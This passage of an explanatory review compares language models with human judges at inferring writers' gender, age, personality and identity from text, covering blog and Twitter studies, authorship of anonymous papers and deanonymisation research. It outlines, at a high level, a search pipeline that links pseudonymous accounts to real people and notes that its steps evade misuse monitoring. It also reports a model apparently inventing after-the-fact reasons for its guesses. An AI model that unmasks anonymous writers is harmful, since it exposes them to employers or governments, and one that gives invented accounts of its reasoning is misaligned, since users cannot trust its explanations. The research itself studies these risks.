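where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Flekova and colleagues' workers, with 75.7% on single users, would be expected to get about 84% on pairs. The blog annotators got 60%.

Part of the difference may come from the texts. The blog posts average roughly 200 words, which may not be much shorter than twenty tweets, but a single post may be about one evening or one film, while twenty tweets usually cover many topics. The bloggers are also young. According to the corpus's home page, *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, 8,240 of the 19,320 were between 13 and 17.

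The annotators may also have been careless. Wen and colleagues do not report the annotators' pay, the time they took or any check like the planted tasks on Twitter. But the annotators would have to have been very careless to explain the result. If attentive readers could match the model's 75%, three of the five annotators would have to have clicked at random to bring the average down to 60%. Choosing different people would probably matter less. *Analyzing crowdsourced assessment of user traits through Twitter posts*, by Flekova, Giorgi and colleagues, reports a related experiment with 1,000 users in which women guessed gender correctly 75% of the time and men 73%. None of these experiments used judges who were known to be good at the task.

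### Memorised blogs and telltale topics

Anyone may download the blogs for non-commercial research, so Llama may have seen them in training. Wen and colleagues give several reasons not to worry about this, but most concern the other tests in their paper. For example, they point out that without worked examples the model did little better than guessing on questions about mathematics and common misconceptions, which suggests it had not memorised the answers. On the blog pairs it did much better than guessing even without examples, so that argument does not apply to them.

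A model that had memorized most of the bloggers would presumably score above 80%, so memorization on that scale is unlikely. Memorizing some of them could still have added a few points.

Better evidence comes from *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 study that tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on essays that OkCupid users wrote for their dating profiles in 2012. In one run, the model identified the writer's gender 90% of the time. Because the profiles might have been in the training data, the researchers also tested it on student essays too recent for it to have seen, and accuracy fell to 80%. The students had written on set topics rather than about themselves, which could explain the whole drop. Whatever the cause, the second test shows that a language model can identify gender 80% of the time without having memorised the author.

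Much of the evidence of a writer's gender comes from the topics they choose. In *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues trained a statistical program on the same blog corpus using different kinds of evidence. The program identified gender correctly 72.0% of the time using only how often a blogger used parts of speech and small words such as "the" and "of". It scored 75.1% using only the 1,000 content words that best separated the groups, and 76.1% using both kinds of evidence. The most useful content words included "boyfriend" and "mom" for women, and "software" and "game" for men. Women also used more pronouns, while men used more prepositions and determiners (words such as "the").

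Argamon and colleagues warn that content words may reflect the collection of texts studied, so a program that relies on them could do worse on other texts. Style alone still gave most of the accuracy. Topic cues can explain a model's 80% score, but not why people reading the same posts scored 60%. The Twitter findings suggest one possible reason: people give the topic too much weight.

### What earlier programs could do

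Argamon and colleagues built their program well before modern language models existed. It gave every word and part of speech a weight for each gender, then added up the weights for the words a blogger had used. Under the bell-curve assumption, its score of 76.1% on single bloggers would correspond to about 84% on pairs, slightly above Llama's result. But it used everything a blogger had posted, 7,250 words on average, while Llama had just one post by each author. The scores therefore can't show which is better at identifying gender, but they do show that a simple program could already find a good deal of information about gender in these blogs.

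Such programs beat the average person in one test but not in another. Flekova and colleagues trained one on 11,196 other Twitter users and ran it on the users their workers had judged. It scored 82.9% on gender, ahead of the average worker's 75.7% but behind the majority vote's 85.8%. However, it was given 100 tweets per user, while each worker read 20. In the Dutch game, the program was given the same few tweets as the players and scored 69% on gender, two points below the average player. Its age estimates were off by 6.1 years, compared with 5.8 for the players.

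| Text | Average person | Majority vote | Trained program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets (Flekova and colleagues) | 76% | 86% (9 people) | 83% | – |
| Dutch tweets (Nguyen and colleagues) | 71% | 84% (about 210 people) | 69% | – |
| Whole blogs (Argamon and colleagues) | – | – | 76% | – |
| Pairs of blog posts (Wen and colleagues) | 60% | – | – | 80% |
| Pairs of blog posts, re-run (Shrivastava and colleagues) | – | – | – | 75–78% |

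*Accuracy on gender. Guessing gives about 50% in every row.*

The programs did not make the same mistakes as people. When Flekova and colleagues combined their program's answer with the share of workers who had guessed "woman", accuracy rose to 87.7%, higher than either alone. They also trained one program on users' true gender, as the users had reported it, and another on the workers' majority guesses. The first scored 85.3% on new users and the second 83.4%. The second also picked up the workers' tendency to mistake men for women and exaggerated it, while the first did not pick up this bias. This is a small practical case of the ceiling argument.

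With language models, nobody has to build a program for each trait. Argamon and colleagues needed thousands of blogs labelled with the blogger's gender, and a program trained on those blogs might fail on another kind of text. Shrivastava and colleagues got 75% from a general-purpose model by asking it a question.

### Age, education and income

Two earlier studies tested language models on more traits than gender. The better known is that of Staab and colleagues, whose Reddit labels came from human readers and so cannot show a model ahead of them. Their results do give an idea of which traits are easiest to read. GPT-4's first answer matched the label in these shares of cases:

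| Trait | GPT-4's agreement with the human label |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The figure for sex is far above anything in the tests with recorded answers, largely because of how the researchers chose the cases. They labelled the sex of only 311 of the 520 users, and then kept only the labels they were reasonably sure of. This excluded users whose comments gave a careful reader no clue to their sex. The Twitter and blog-pair tests included such people, which lowered everyone's score. The income figure is uncertain because only 40 labels were left. GPT-4 matched 25 of them, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Staab and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to answer "low income" for people they had labelled as having no income.

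GPT-4 may sometimes have inferred more from the comments than the researchers could. The researchers had needed the name of the forum, such as one for residents of Houston, to assign 51 of the labels. GPT-4 got many of these right from the comments alone. However, the researchers were working out the truth as best they could and were not competing with the model on equal terms.

*Language Models Model Us* tested GPT-3.5 against independent answers that dating-site users had given about themselves. The model read about 300 words by each user and had to choose from a short list of answers for each trait.

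| Trait | Always giving the commonest answer | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| College education | 56% | 79% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| Age (30 and under, or over 30) | 53% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

The gender result depended little on obvious clues. Accuracy fell only from 90% to 88% when the researchers removed profiles containing words that indicated the writer's gender. The result in the table excludes these profiles.

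On sexual orientation, GPT-3.5 did far worse than the baseline, which is high because 93% of the users were straight. The model was wrong about 33 of every 100 users. At most 7 of those 33 were not straight, so it must have labelled at least 26 straight people as gay or bisexual.

GPT-3.5 had a different fault when judging age. It chose the right age group more often than someone who always gave the more common one, but its stated probabilities scored slightly worse than always saying 50%. The researchers used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all possible answers, so always saying 50% on a two-way question scores 0.50. GPT-3.5 scored 0.53 because it was too confident when it was wrong. After the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match how often it was actually right, its score improved to 0.31.

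No people judged the dating profiles, so this study cannot show whether GPT-3.5 was more accurate than a human reader. Its 86% accuracy on gender is ten points above the average worker's accuracy on Twitter users, but people describing themselves to possible partners probably reveal more than people tweeting about their day. A fair comparison would need human judges to read the same 300 words.

For education, the two studies show only that models can do better than always guessing the most common answer, or that they agree with a human reader fairly often. Neither study compares models with people on recorded facts about education, so neither shows which would be more accurate. For income, the only evidence is the small set of human labels. Models might do well on education because spelling, vocabulary and job titles all give clues to schooling, but people also have a lifetime's practice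 in judging one another's class and education.

Age has a better human baseline for comparison, but it is low. Workers who guessed age from English tweets were on average only 1.3 years closer than someone who guessed the mean age every time, which leaves a model much room to do better. Flekova and colleagues mention that a trained program had reached a correlation of about 0.85 with age on social media data, compared with 0.42 for their own workers' single guesses, though on different text. Testing a language model on the same tweets could quickly show whether it is more accurate than the workers, but GPT-3.5's modest result on dating profiles is a reason not to assume that it would beat them easily.

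### Do stronger models read better?

All the models in these tests are now old, and the evidence that newer ones would do better is mixed. In Staab and colleagues' test, accuracy rose steadily with model size, from 51% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 66% for the 70-billion version and 85.5% for GPT-4. They also tested GPT-4 on tweets from a 2018 author-profiling contest, where the users' gender was on record, and report that it beat every earlier program by a wide margin. But *Language Models Model Us* briefly compares GPT-3.5 with a version of GPT-4 and reports the surprising result that there was no clear difference.

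One explanation is that inferring different traits takes different abilities. Connecting a "hook turn" with Melbourne takes knowledge of the world, and larger models have more of it. Guessing gender from a few hundred words mostly means weighing many small clues, and a smaller model may already pick up most of the clues in the text. If so, newer models should improve more on location and occupation than on gender, and the remaining errors on gender would mainly involve people whose writing is not typical of their gender.

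Tests with invented authors cannot answer the question, although they are easier to run and involve no real person's private life. *Language Models Model Us* describes a study, supervised by Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, in which a language model played people with assigned characteristics. GPT-4 then identified the assigned age 88% of the time, gender 93% and socioeconomic status 95%. The age and gender scores are higher than GPT-3.5's on real dating profiles, as one would expect if a model playing a teenager and a model trying to spot one rely on the same stereotypes. Staab and colleagues simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4, one trying to draw out personal details and the other playing a user told not to reveal them. The first copy identified the user's sex only 68% of the time and age 50%. The scores depend heavily on how the invented person has been told to behave.

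### Native language

A writer's first language is another recorded fact that people may be able to infer from text, since learners carry habits from one language into another. Argamon and colleagues tested their program on English essays of 579 to 846 words by university students from Russia, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria, France and Spain. The program identified the first language correctly 65.1% of the time from style alone and 82.3% from content words, compared with 20% for random guessing.

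The higher figure is probably less meaningful, because the students wrote on assigned topics, the instructions may have differed between countries, and the most useful words for spotting Bulgarians included "bulgaria" and "bulgarian". The stylistic clues are more likely to work on other texts. Russian, Czech and Bulgarian have no separate word for "the", and speakers of these languages tended to leave it out. French speakers often wrote "indeed", which has a common French counterpart. In related work, some of the same researchers also used spelling mistakes and other errors as clues, such as "outhor" for "author", and reached more than 80% accuracy without relying on the topic.

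Argamon and colleagues had no human judges for this task. A study that added them would need to choose carefully, because a model could easily beat a reader who knows only English and still lose to a teacher who has marked essays by Russian and Spanish students for years. The English-only reader may notice a missing "the" without knowing what it suggests about the writer's first language, while the teacher would recognise the pattern at once.

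## Naming the author: controlled tests and reports from use

The most specific guess a reader can make about an author is a name. Like gender or age, the name is a recorded fact, but there may be millions of possible answers, far more than for either of those.

The difficulty of naming a text's author depends mostly on the number of candidates. Suppose a text is 1,000 times as likely to come from its real author as from any other candidate. If there are five candidates, all equally plausible beforehand, a judge who weighs this evidence correctly will be 99.6% sure of the name. If there are a million, the judge will be only 0.1% sure. A good score on a short list is therefore weak evidence that a model could identify an author from among everyone in the world.

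There are also two ways to identify an author. One is stylometry, which means recognising an author's habits of wording, punctuation and sentence structure. The other is knowing who works on what. If only one laboratory studies a certain enzyme, anybody who knows that can guess where an anonymous paper about it came from, however it is written. A model that beats people in this second way may do so only because it has memorised facts about more authors.

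### Five candidates for an anonymous paper

In double-blind review, which is common in computer science and the social sciences, reviewers judge a paper without knowing who wrote it. Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested whether models could identify the author from the title and abstract alone in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*. For each paper, they gave the model the names of the last author and four other people, usually researchers on similar topics suggested by the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. The model had to rank the five names and give each a confidence score.

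The test drew on more than 12,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. The two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3-70B, had documented training cutoffs in 2023, so they were unlikely to have memorized the papers. Gloire and Mitra also removed papers that resembled earlier preprints. When they checked 200 of the remaining papers by hand, they found an earlier version of just one.

Twenty graduate researchers with experience in machine learning and related fields each judged five machine-learning papers, also from titles and abstracts. They ranked the true author first 11% of the time, compared with 42% for Qwen. Gloire and Mitra describe this as a nearly fourfold improvement.

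However, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. People also did worse than guessing on the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point when the true author comes first, 1/2 when second, 1/3 when third and so on, and averages the points. Random rankings of five names would score

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\frac15\right)\approx 0.46$$

People scored 0.36, and the top of their 95% confidence interval was 0.41. Qwen scored 0.62.

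| Share of cases with the true author in the | First place | Top two | Top three | Top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| People | 11% | 23% | 41% | 61% |
| People, with their rankings reversed | 39% | 59% | 77% | 89% |
| Llama 3 | 40% | 60% | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 42% | 62% | 76% | 88% |

People ranked the true author last in 39 of the 100 judgments. Someone who knew nothing about any of the candidates should do this about 20% of the time, so ignorance alone does not explain the result. Gloire and Mitra do not discuss this problem.

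Ties could be responsible. The researchers calculated people's rankings from their confidence scores and describe no rule for equal scores. A participant who recognised none of the names might have given all five the same score. If the analysis placed the true author behind everyone with an equal score, that participant would have been counted as ranking the author last. If this happened in 24 of the 100 judgments and people guessed at random in the rest, the true author would be first in 15% of cases, in the top two in 30%, in the top three in 46% and in the top four in 61%. These figures are close to the real ones, though a little too high for the first three places.

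A reversed scale fits the data even better. Reversing people's rankings, as in the third row of the table, makes their results almost identical to Llama 3's. This may be a coincidence, and nothing in the paper indicates that anyone mixed up the scale. But if someone did, people and models performed about equally well.

If the other four names included famous researchers, participants may also have been misled into choosing them over a less famous true author. The paper does not state whether the twenty participants read different papers. If they all read the same five, one or two misleading cases could have lowered the average.

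Until someone finds the cause, the 11% cannot serve as a human baseline. The study shows that both models match abstracts to names far better than chance, but not that they do better than an attentive researcher. Gloire and Mitra acknowledge that senior scholars who know a field's research groups might do better than graduate researchers.

Another difference is that people judged only machine-learning papers, while the models' overall scores cover many fields, some of them easier. When the researchers kept each model's most likely names until their combined confidence reached 50%, the lists averaged about two names and included the true author for 66% of medical papers but only 58% of computer science papers.

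Much of the models' success came from matching topics to people. When the other four names came from randomly chosen fields, Qwen's accuracy rose from 42% to 69%. When Gloire and Mitra instead took the names from OpenAlex, a catalogue that seemed to supply candidates more similar to the true author, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 40% to 37%. Style may also have contributed, because the abstracts kept their original wording, although Gloire and Mitra say they excluded stylistic cues.

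Combining the two models' answers gave 42% accuracy, no better than Qwen alone, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Having one model revise the other's answers reduced accuracy to 35%. The researchers had first let the models name any author, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse.

### Searching for a person by what they reveal

A model with access to a search engine can look for an author it has not memorised. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the people behind online accounts. In their simplest set-up, one model summarised a person's posts and another searched the web for someone who fitted the summary. Their larger experiments had four stages. A model extracted revealing details from the posts, a search found the most similar profiles in a large collection, and a stronger model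 picked the best match. The system then estimated how likely the match was to be right, and gave no name if the estimate was too low.

Because the system can decline to answer, the researchers scored it on both recall (here, the share it names correctly out of all the people sought) and precision (the share of the names it gives that are correct).

| Task | People sought | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
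| Hacker News users, by web search | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit, by web search | 25 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers, by web search | 36 | 25% | 90% |
| Scientists interviewed by an AI system, by web search | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| LinkedIn members, among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit film fans, among 9,781 accounts | 9,781 | 3% | 99% |

For ethical reasons, most of these people were not really anonymous. The Hacker News users, for example, had linked their own LinkedIn pages, which gave the researchers a reliable way to check identifications after removing names, links and other direct identifiers. People who link their accounts may also share other details about themselves more freely, so Lermen and colleagues warn that their figures may overstate recall for people trying to hide.

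The scientists are the most realistic case. Anthropic had published transcripts of interviews with them after removing some identifying details. The system named 11 of the 33. Nobody had an answer key, so the researchers checked the names by hand and judged 9 to be correct. Another researcher, Tianshi Li, had earlier identified 6 of 24.

The system found people much more often when they had revealed more. At 90% precision, it found 3% of film fans who had discussed just one film in both sets of posts, but 48% of those who had discussed ten or more. The number of candidates had less effect. The system found 68% of the LinkedIn members among 1,000 Hacker News accounts and 55% among 89,000. Extending the trend to a million accounts gives a rough projection of about 45%.

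In all the larger tests mentioned so far, the right account was somewhere in the collection. A real investigator often cannot know that. Let π be the share of people sought who have an account in the collection. Let *T* be the share of these whom the system matches correctly and *F* the share whom it matches with the wrong account. For people without an account, let *N* be the share for whom it gives a name anyway. Then

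$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+\pi F+(1-\pi)N}$$

Suppose *T* is 50%, *F* is 3% and *N* is 1%. If everyone has an account, 94% of the names are correct. If only one person in a hundred has one, only 33% are correct, because people without accounts now far outnumber those with them, and even a low rate of false alarms among them produces many wrong names.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one in 10,000 people had a match, their system could still find about 9% of those who did, and 90% of the names it gave would be correct. This estimate is fragile because it holds only if the system gave no false names for the roughly 5,000 profiles they tested that had no match. Even with no errors in 5,000 profiles, the true error rate could be about 6 in 10,000, and at that rate nearly all the names would be wrong. The researchers caution that their figures are unreliable when matches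 are this rare.

On the LinkedIn task, the system's recall was 45%, compared with 0.1% for an older program that compared lists of attributes such as employers and cities. Lermen and colleagues write that the system does in minutes "what could take hours for a dedicated human investigator", but they did not time or score any people on the task. They also don't claim that the system is more able than a human investigator. They think it uses clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, and that the real change is that using them has become cheap. Each web search cost between $1 and $4.

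### Style without the subject

Gloire and Mitra's models and Lermen and colleagues' system relied largely on what people wrote about. Authorship verification can test style more directly. The judge reads two texts and decides whether the same person wrote both, so having heard of the author doesn't help. If the researchers also make same-author and different-author pairs equally likely to share a subject, the judge can't use the subject as a clue.

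Authorship verification, which means deciding whether two texts have the same author, would be a good way to compare people with models, because random guessing gets half the pairs right and both sides have the same information. According to *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (2025), far fewer papers study verification than attribution (choosing who wrote a text), and researchers have only begun to explore how well language models can do verification. There seems to be no comparison of people and current models on the same pairs.

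*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models on the harder task of naming an author without a list of candidates. The strongest current models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, can name a human author from a single text, but they still have difficulty with less-known authors. They can also often tell which company's AI produced a text, and they distinguish AI text from human writing about as well as specialised detectors do. Identifying which AI wrote a text is a much narrower task than naming a human author, since the researchers used only 34 AI models from 11 laboratories, while the possible human authors are countless.

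### Writers who tested models on themselves

Most of the striking evidence comes from people who gave a model their own writing. In an early test, a user gave the GPT-4 base model a comment by Gwern Branwen, a prolific essayist, followed by the words "comment by". The model gave Gwern's name a probability of about 92%. It gave Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, a probability of about 6% for her comment on the same post.

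The second result may be more informative than the first. The model assigned Barnes's name about 1,100 times as high a probability after reading her comment as it did after reading Gwern's comment. Her comment was therefore strong evidence, but the probability started so low that it reached only 6%. Gwern had more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong, which made his name a likely guess even without evidence from his style.

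In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper tested whether the newly released Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from her writing, and reported the results in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* in The Argument. The model named her as the most likely author from 125 words of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series. ChatGPT guessed the commentator Matt Yglesias, and Google's Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Claude also named her from a student's progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written fifteen years earlier. It needed about 500 words of the novel.

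To rule out some simple explanations, she turned off the model's memory and used a private session, then got the same answer on a friend's computer and through Anthropic's programming interface. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) brought her account to a wider audience. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle on her own test, in which Claude needed 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction novel to name her.

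Piper's fame may have helped, but a less prominent writer reports in *Claude knows who you are* that Opus 4.7 reliably named the author of two new paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject the writer had hardly mentioned online. Others who tried the test had mixed results. One person counted four successes and four failures, and thought the successes depended more on subject than on style.

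Users of Claude Fable 5, a larger Anthropic model, have mostly reported the reverse test, in which they gave the model their own names, told it not to search the web and asked for information about themselves. It described the work of several people with modest reputations, and gave one researcher a detailed account of a paper that had been cited eleven times. These reports don't show that Fable 5 can recognise the users' writing, but a model can't name authors it has no information about, and larger models seem to have information about more people.

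### Style, subject or a likely default

Olli Järviniemi, a Finnish researcher who writes on LessWrong, reports both failures and successes in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, which makes his account more useful than most. He gave the model two short messages to friends, one of which mentioned a list of Finns, and asked it thirty times who had written them. It answered with his name 12 times, "Oliver Järviniemi" once, and Kaj Sotala, another Finnish LessWrong writer, 17 times. The model had evidently identified the author as a Finn from that community, but it often chose the wrong one.

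The model did better with longer texts. It consistently named him from a 500-word English passage about programming a card game, although he had written the passage after the model's training ended and had not put it online. He had earlier published code for the same game, so the model could have identified him from the topic. But it still named him six times out of six when he removed the paragraph that revealed which game it was.

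He also shortened an essay on the philosophy of science from the end until the model stopped recognising him. Removing one awkward sentence about his worry that others would dismiss something as "non-Objective" reduced the model's successes from 6 out of 12 to none. He takes this as a sign that style matters, although the sentence also reflects how he thinks.

The possibility that the model has favourite answers is harder to rule out. When Järviniemi gave it a single bland sentence about a conversation with his mother and insisted on a name, its most common answer was Scott Alexander. A reader commenting on The Argument suggested that Piper had become a default guess, because she had often asked AI models to identify her writing and the model might have learned this in training. If a model names Piper whenever someone asks who wrote a thoughtful essay, it will pass every test she runs on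 her own writing, even if it doesn't recognise her style.

Piper's tests on her friends partly fit this objection. Claude could not name a friend who had published little, but it guessed two other members of the same online chat group, one of whom was Piper. She thinks friends pick up one another's writing habits. Both explanations could be true. Someone would have to give the model many texts of the same kind by other people and count how often it wrongly named Piper to separate the two.

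Claude's own explanations are not conclusive evidence of how it identifies an author. After correctly naming Piper as the author of a film review, it explained that effective altruists, members of a movement she is associated with, famously love the film. Piper thinks this is untrue and suspects that the model invents such reasons after it has chosen a name.

### From successes to a success rate

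The self-tests show that a model can sometimes name the author of a short unpublished text. This is significant because unpublished text rules out the simplest kind of memorisation. However, the tests don't show how often a model succeeds. If a thousand writers tried the test and the model recognised thirty, those thirty would have a striking result to report, while most of the others would probably not write about theirs. Readers could then see dozens of successes and hardly any failures.

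Mills objects in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that the much-discussed cases involve well-known writers. Piper agrees that people without much public writing under their own names are safe from this kind of test for now. The jiu-jitsu example shows that a writer does not have to be famous to be identified, but that writer had still published a good deal online.

Results also change between versions of a model. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, by the person who ran the jiu-jitsu test, reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never gave the right name. Another user found that Opus 4.8 recognised one of their drafts but not another. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had trained the model not to identify people, while others pointed out that it was also worse at unrelated tasks. A refusal doesn't show that the model can't identify the author, and even a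 wrong guess may understate its ability.

None of these tests included human judges. Piper's editor might well have recognised her column from 125 words, with the advantage of knowing which writers were working on what. A fair comparison would give editors and models the same unpublished passages by a few hundred writers, some famous and some obscure, and allow both to answer "I don't know." The editors would need to know the writers' work; otherwise the test would mainly measure whose names they had heard.

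In such a test, an editor might match the model on familiar writers but do worse on the rest. No editor can know the style of every columnist, blogger and novelist on the internet, while a model may have been trained on work by most of them. The model would be more accurate overall even if it were no more perceptive than the editor about any given passage. The reason for its success would matter little to a writer who wants to stay anonymous.

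### What happens to anonymity

Lermen and colleagues argue that most people who write under a pseudonym have relied on the effort it would take to identify them. Someone might have spent days identifying a famous leaker, but not a person who wrote a rude restaurant review. When a search costs a few dollars, an employer could look for people who wrote anonymous complaints, and a government could look for thousands of its critics.

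People who publish little under their own names are protected from a model that recognises style, because it has nothing to compare, but they are less protected from a system that searches by content. A LinkedIn page lists jobs, schools and cities in plain words and contains almost no style, but it was often enough to find its owner's Hacker News account. Rewriting a post with an AI tool would hide the author's phrasing but not personal details, such as being a nurse in a particular town who keeps bees.

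Wrong names can also do harm. At 90% precision, one in ten of the names given is wrong. In a discussion of *Claude doesn't know who you are*, one reader noted that an official looking for the author of a banned pamphlet could not easily check the model's answer, whereas an engineer who asks for help with a machine can see whether it works. Similarly, a peer reviewer who asks a model to choose among five likely authors may favour or penalise a paper because of someone who had nothing to do with it. Even on Gloire and Mitra's figures, Qwen's first choice was wrong 58% of the time.

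Such searches are hard to prevent. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk downloads and that AI companies watch for misuse, but they are pessimistic about monitoring because each step of their method looks like ordinary summarising or searching. They withheld their code and exact search instructions for the same reason.

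## Personality: tests against questionnaires

Researchers score guesses about an author's personality against the author's own answers to a questionnaire, because there is no record of how sociable or careful someone is, as there is of their age. People rarely publish those answers, so any lead that models have over people should be smaller for personality than for gender.

### The Big Five

Most of this research uses the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organisation and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (empathy and cooperativeness) and neuroticism (emotional instability). Some psychologists reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability. Each trait is a scale, and most people fall near the middle.

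A common questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 statements, with eight to ten for each trait. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight concern extraversion. Being talkative counts towards it and being reserved counts against it, so a 2 for "reserved" becomes a 4. The person's extraversion score is the average of the eight ratings after these reversals, so a total of 28 gives a score of 3.5. Some researchers use a version with only ten statements, two for each trait, which is quicker but much noisier.

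Researchers usually report how closely a judge's ratings correlate with these scores. The correlations are mostly low, and it helps to translate them into right and wrong answers. If ratings and scores both follow bell curves and correlate at *r*, a judge who says whether each person is above or below average will be right with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For a correlation of 0.30 this is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. For 0.45 it is 65%, and for 0.70 it is 75%.

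### Why even a perfect judge would fall short of 1

People who fill in the same questionnaire twice seldom give exactly the same answers. *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2023) reports that scores on the Czech version of the Big Five Inventory correlate at about 0.79 with the same people's scores two months later. The Czech version's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not noise, ranges from 0.65 to 0.83.

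Noise in either measure lowers the correlation between them. If $R_q$ is the reliability of the questionnaire and $R_j$ that of the judge's ratings, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_q R_j}$$

Suppose the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80. Ratings from a judge who knew everybody's personality exactly would correlate with it at only √0.80, or 0.89. Real judges' ratings also contain error. If those ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the highest correlation they can reach is √(0.80 × 0.60), or 0.69. An observed correlation of 0.31 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.45.

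Neither people nor models come near this limit when reading a stranger's text. Most of the low scores below must therefore occur because the text contains too little information or because the judge misses what is there.

People can also be systematically wrong about themselves. *Personality Data*, from a W. W. Norton psychology textbook, explains that self-reports assume you are probably the best expert on your own personality, but warns that the truth is less simple. If everyone overrated themselves by half a point, correlations with the questionnaire scores would not change. But if vain people overrate themselves more than modest people do, a perceptive judge will disagree with the questionnaire and be scored as less accurate.

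### Strangers, friends and partners

Strangers who meet face to face usually judge extraversion best, but written thoughts seem to reveal other traits. In *Let me read your mind*, Holleran and Mehl (2008) had nine untrained judges rate the personalities of 90 people from essays of whatever came to mind. According to the British Psychological Society, the judges did best on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and less well on extraversion and openness. The Society also questions how candid students would be in a twenty-minute essay for a psychology experiment.

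How accurate strangers appear depends partly on whether researchers score them singly or average their ratings. If one judge's ratings correlate at $r_1$ with the self-reports, and any two judges' ratings correlate at *c* with each other, the average of *n* equally good judges will correlate at

$$r_n=r_1\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}}$$

With $r_1$ at 0.20 and *c* at 0.30, a panel of nine judges scores 0.33. A model that scored 0.30 would therefore be more accurate than each of these judges alone but less accurate than the panel.

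Some people are also better judges than others. *Individual differences in accurately judging personality from text* reports that the more accurate judges had larger vocabularies and read more for pleasure, especially fiction, but that accuracy was unrelated to scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. An experiment that recruited keen novel readers would therefore set a higher human baseline than one that recruited whoever was available.

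Researchers at Cornell University found that the impressions people formed from Facebook updates differed substantially from how the people who wrote them saw themselves, according to Neuroscience News. Updates with pictures or other media gave a more accurate impression than text alone.

Friends and partners have years of other evidence. Derner and colleagues asked 155 Czech adults and teenagers, chosen to resemble the population in gender, age and education, to complete the Big Five Inventory. Someone who had a frequent and sincere relationship with each participant then completed it about them. The two sets of scores correlated at between 0.20 and 0.70, depending on the trait. Part of friends' and partners' advantage over strangers may come from the questionnaire, since answering eight or more questions about a trait gives a steadier score than a single rating.

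### People and a model on the same letters

Derner and colleagues ran one of the few studies that gave the same texts to people and a language model and scored both against self-reports of personality. Each participant wrote four letters of roughly 200 words: a job application, an invitation to join a holiday, a complaint about housing and an apology to someone close. Two graduates, a woman of 65 and a man of 35, learned what the Big Five traits mean and rated the writer of every letter. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, rated the same 620 letters on the same scales. The researchers asked it for each rating five times and averaged the results.

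GPT-3.5 had smaller errors than either human rater on most traits, and only the partners did better. But its correlations with the self-reports were no higher than the raters', and all of them were between about 0 and 0.16. With 155 people, the margin of error on correlations this small is about ±0.16, so neither the model nor the raters clearly did better than chance on most traits.

The model could have had smaller errors simply because it gave less varied ratings, as it did for extraversion. Suppose that people's true scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, and that two judges both have the right average and a correlation of 0.10 with the truth. One spreads ratings as widely as the true scores, while the other spreads them half as widely. Their mean squared errors are

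$$1+1-2(0.10)(1)(1)=1.80$$

$$1+0.25-2(0.10)(1)(0.5)=1.15$$

The second judge learned no more from the letters than the first but makes much smaller errors. Giving everybody the average score would reduce the error further, to 1. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that GPT-3.5 read the letters better or worse than the two raters. The model also tended to give flattering scores on every trait.

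*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as showing that human raters and partners consistently outperformed GPT-4. The model was GPT-3.5, and neither the errors nor the correlations support the claim for the two raters. The claim is correct for the partners, but they knew the letter writers and did not have to rely on the letters.

The letters may also have been unusually hard to judge personality from, because almost everyone tries to sound conscientious in a job application and kind in an apology. Two raters are too few to represent people in general, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model. Repeating the study with a current model and a panel of good judges would be cheap and much more informative.

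### Facebook posts and conversations

Models do better on ordinary posts, where people choose their own subjects. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 adults who had completed a 100-item questionnaire and shared their Facebook updates. The models read each person's 200 most recent updates, which averaged 17 words each, in batches of 20. Their ratings correlated with the self-reports at an average of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. GPT-4's correlations ranged from 0.26 for conscientiousness to 0.33 for openness. Far fewer than 200 updates were enough for most of this accuracy.

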